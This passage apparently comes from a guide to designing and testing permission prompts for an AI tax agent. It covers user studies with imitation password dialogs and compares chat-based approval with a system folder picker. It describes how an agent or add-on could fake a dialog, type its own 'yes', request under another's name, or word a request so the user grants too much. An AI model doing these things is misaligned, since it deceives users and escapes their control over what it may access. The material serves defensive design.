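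### Testing people

The six tests can't show whether a taxpayer would fall for a copied dialog that asks for a password, and neither can asking people whether they would notice. In the study by Li and colleagues, 75.3% of the 303 participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% reported anything odd after working with a compromised agent. People with high and low confidence noticed the attacks at nearly the same rate, between 8% and 9%. The attacks corrupted the agent's work rather than its permission dialogs, but the results are a good reason not to rely on people's predictions about themselves.

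A better study gives people a realistic task and shows them an imitation dialog without warning. For the tax agent, participants could sort sample receipts, believing they are testing the agent's usefulness. Participants should be potential users, not the developers' colleagues. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants with advanced coding expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than the others.

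Participants should first answer a few genuine requests, so that the imitation dialog interrupts ordinary work. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did this with two real games before the one they controlled. They also told participants that the game websites were outside the university's control, since people might otherwise have trusted the dialog because they trusted the researchers.

The study needs a randomly assigned comparison group that sees a genuine dialog at the same point in the task. If 40% of participants refuse the imitation but 38% also refuse the genuine dialog, people can hardly tell the two apart. All 11 groups in the study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues saw imitations, so that study measured how many people gave away a password but not how well they could tell a real dialog from a fake one. Each group needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in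 the share of people fooled.

The researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a mistake. Yan judged each action by whether the task required it and by what the participant personally preferred, and these two standards can conflict. For an imitation dialog, the simplest measure is what the log shows the person clicked or typed. Some people will leave early, and leaving out those who had already seen the imitation could make a dialog look safer than it is. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues counted all six people who quit their study after seeing the imitation, three of whom had entered a password and never returned.

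Because such a study deceives people, an ethics committee should approve it before it starts. Participants agree to take part, work only with invented documents, and know they can stop at any time. If the imitation asks for a password, the researchers should never receive it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues sent only the password's length to their server and kept the password in the participant's browser, encrypted with a key the browser no longer had.

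Before revealing the deception, the researchers can ask a neutral question, such as whether anything seemed unusual. They then explain which dialog was false and why they needed to hide this, and tell participants that being fooled was not their fault. Participants should be able to withdraw their data, and anyone who typed a real password needs advice on changing it.

In the study by Li and colleagues, people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing security warnings, so trust ratings can't replace these measurements. Interrupting warnings raised the share who noticed something to 25%, compared with 8.6% for the notice at the start. But the paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so this comparison is less certain than the finding that most people missed the attacks.

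### Two designs for the receipts folder

Suppose a developer has two ways for the tax agent to get the receipts folder. In the first, the agent runs under the taxpayer's account, asks in its own chat and treats a typed "yes" as approval. In the second, the host program described earlier opens the operating system's folder picker and gives the agent's sandbox access to only the chosen folder. The sandbox has no access to the desktop.

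The table shows expected results based on how the two designs work, not measurements. The second design passes only if the sandbox and the host program do what the developer intended, which the tests have to confirm.

| Test | Text approval in the agent's chat | System folder picker |
|---|---|---|
| Total mediation | Fails: the agent can open any of the taxpayer's files without asking | Passes for files; sending mail needs a mediator of its own |
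| No imitation | Fails: the agent can write the same question | Passes: the agent can't open windows, but it can still ask for a password in the chat |
| True requester | Fails: an add-on can ask in the agent's name | Fails if the picker names only the host program and an add-on made the request |
| A person answers | Fails: the agent can write "yes" in the same channel | Passes: the agent has no pointer or keyboard outside its sandbox |
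| Real action shown | Fails: the agent words the question | Passes for the choice of folder; the picker doesn't show what the agent will do with the contents |
| Only that action executes | Fails: nothing ties the "yes" to one folder | Passes, but the grant also covers files that someone adds to the folder later |

The reviewer can reject the first design after one unapproved reading of a bank statement, without running 300 trials. A study with people is also unnecessary, because nobody can distinguish two identical lines of text. Moving this agent into a sandbox would fix the first row, but the other rows would still fail as long as the agent words the question and can write the answer.

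The picker currently fails the third test. The host can fix this by starting each add-on in its own sandbox and showing the add-on's verified name before the picker opens. The reviewer then repeats the test. A user study is also worthwhile, because the agent can still persuade the taxpayer to choose too much. One group could see a request for "receipts from 2025" and another a request for the whole Documents folder with a plausible reason. Comparing the share of people who pick Documents in each group would show how much the agent's words influence the choice.
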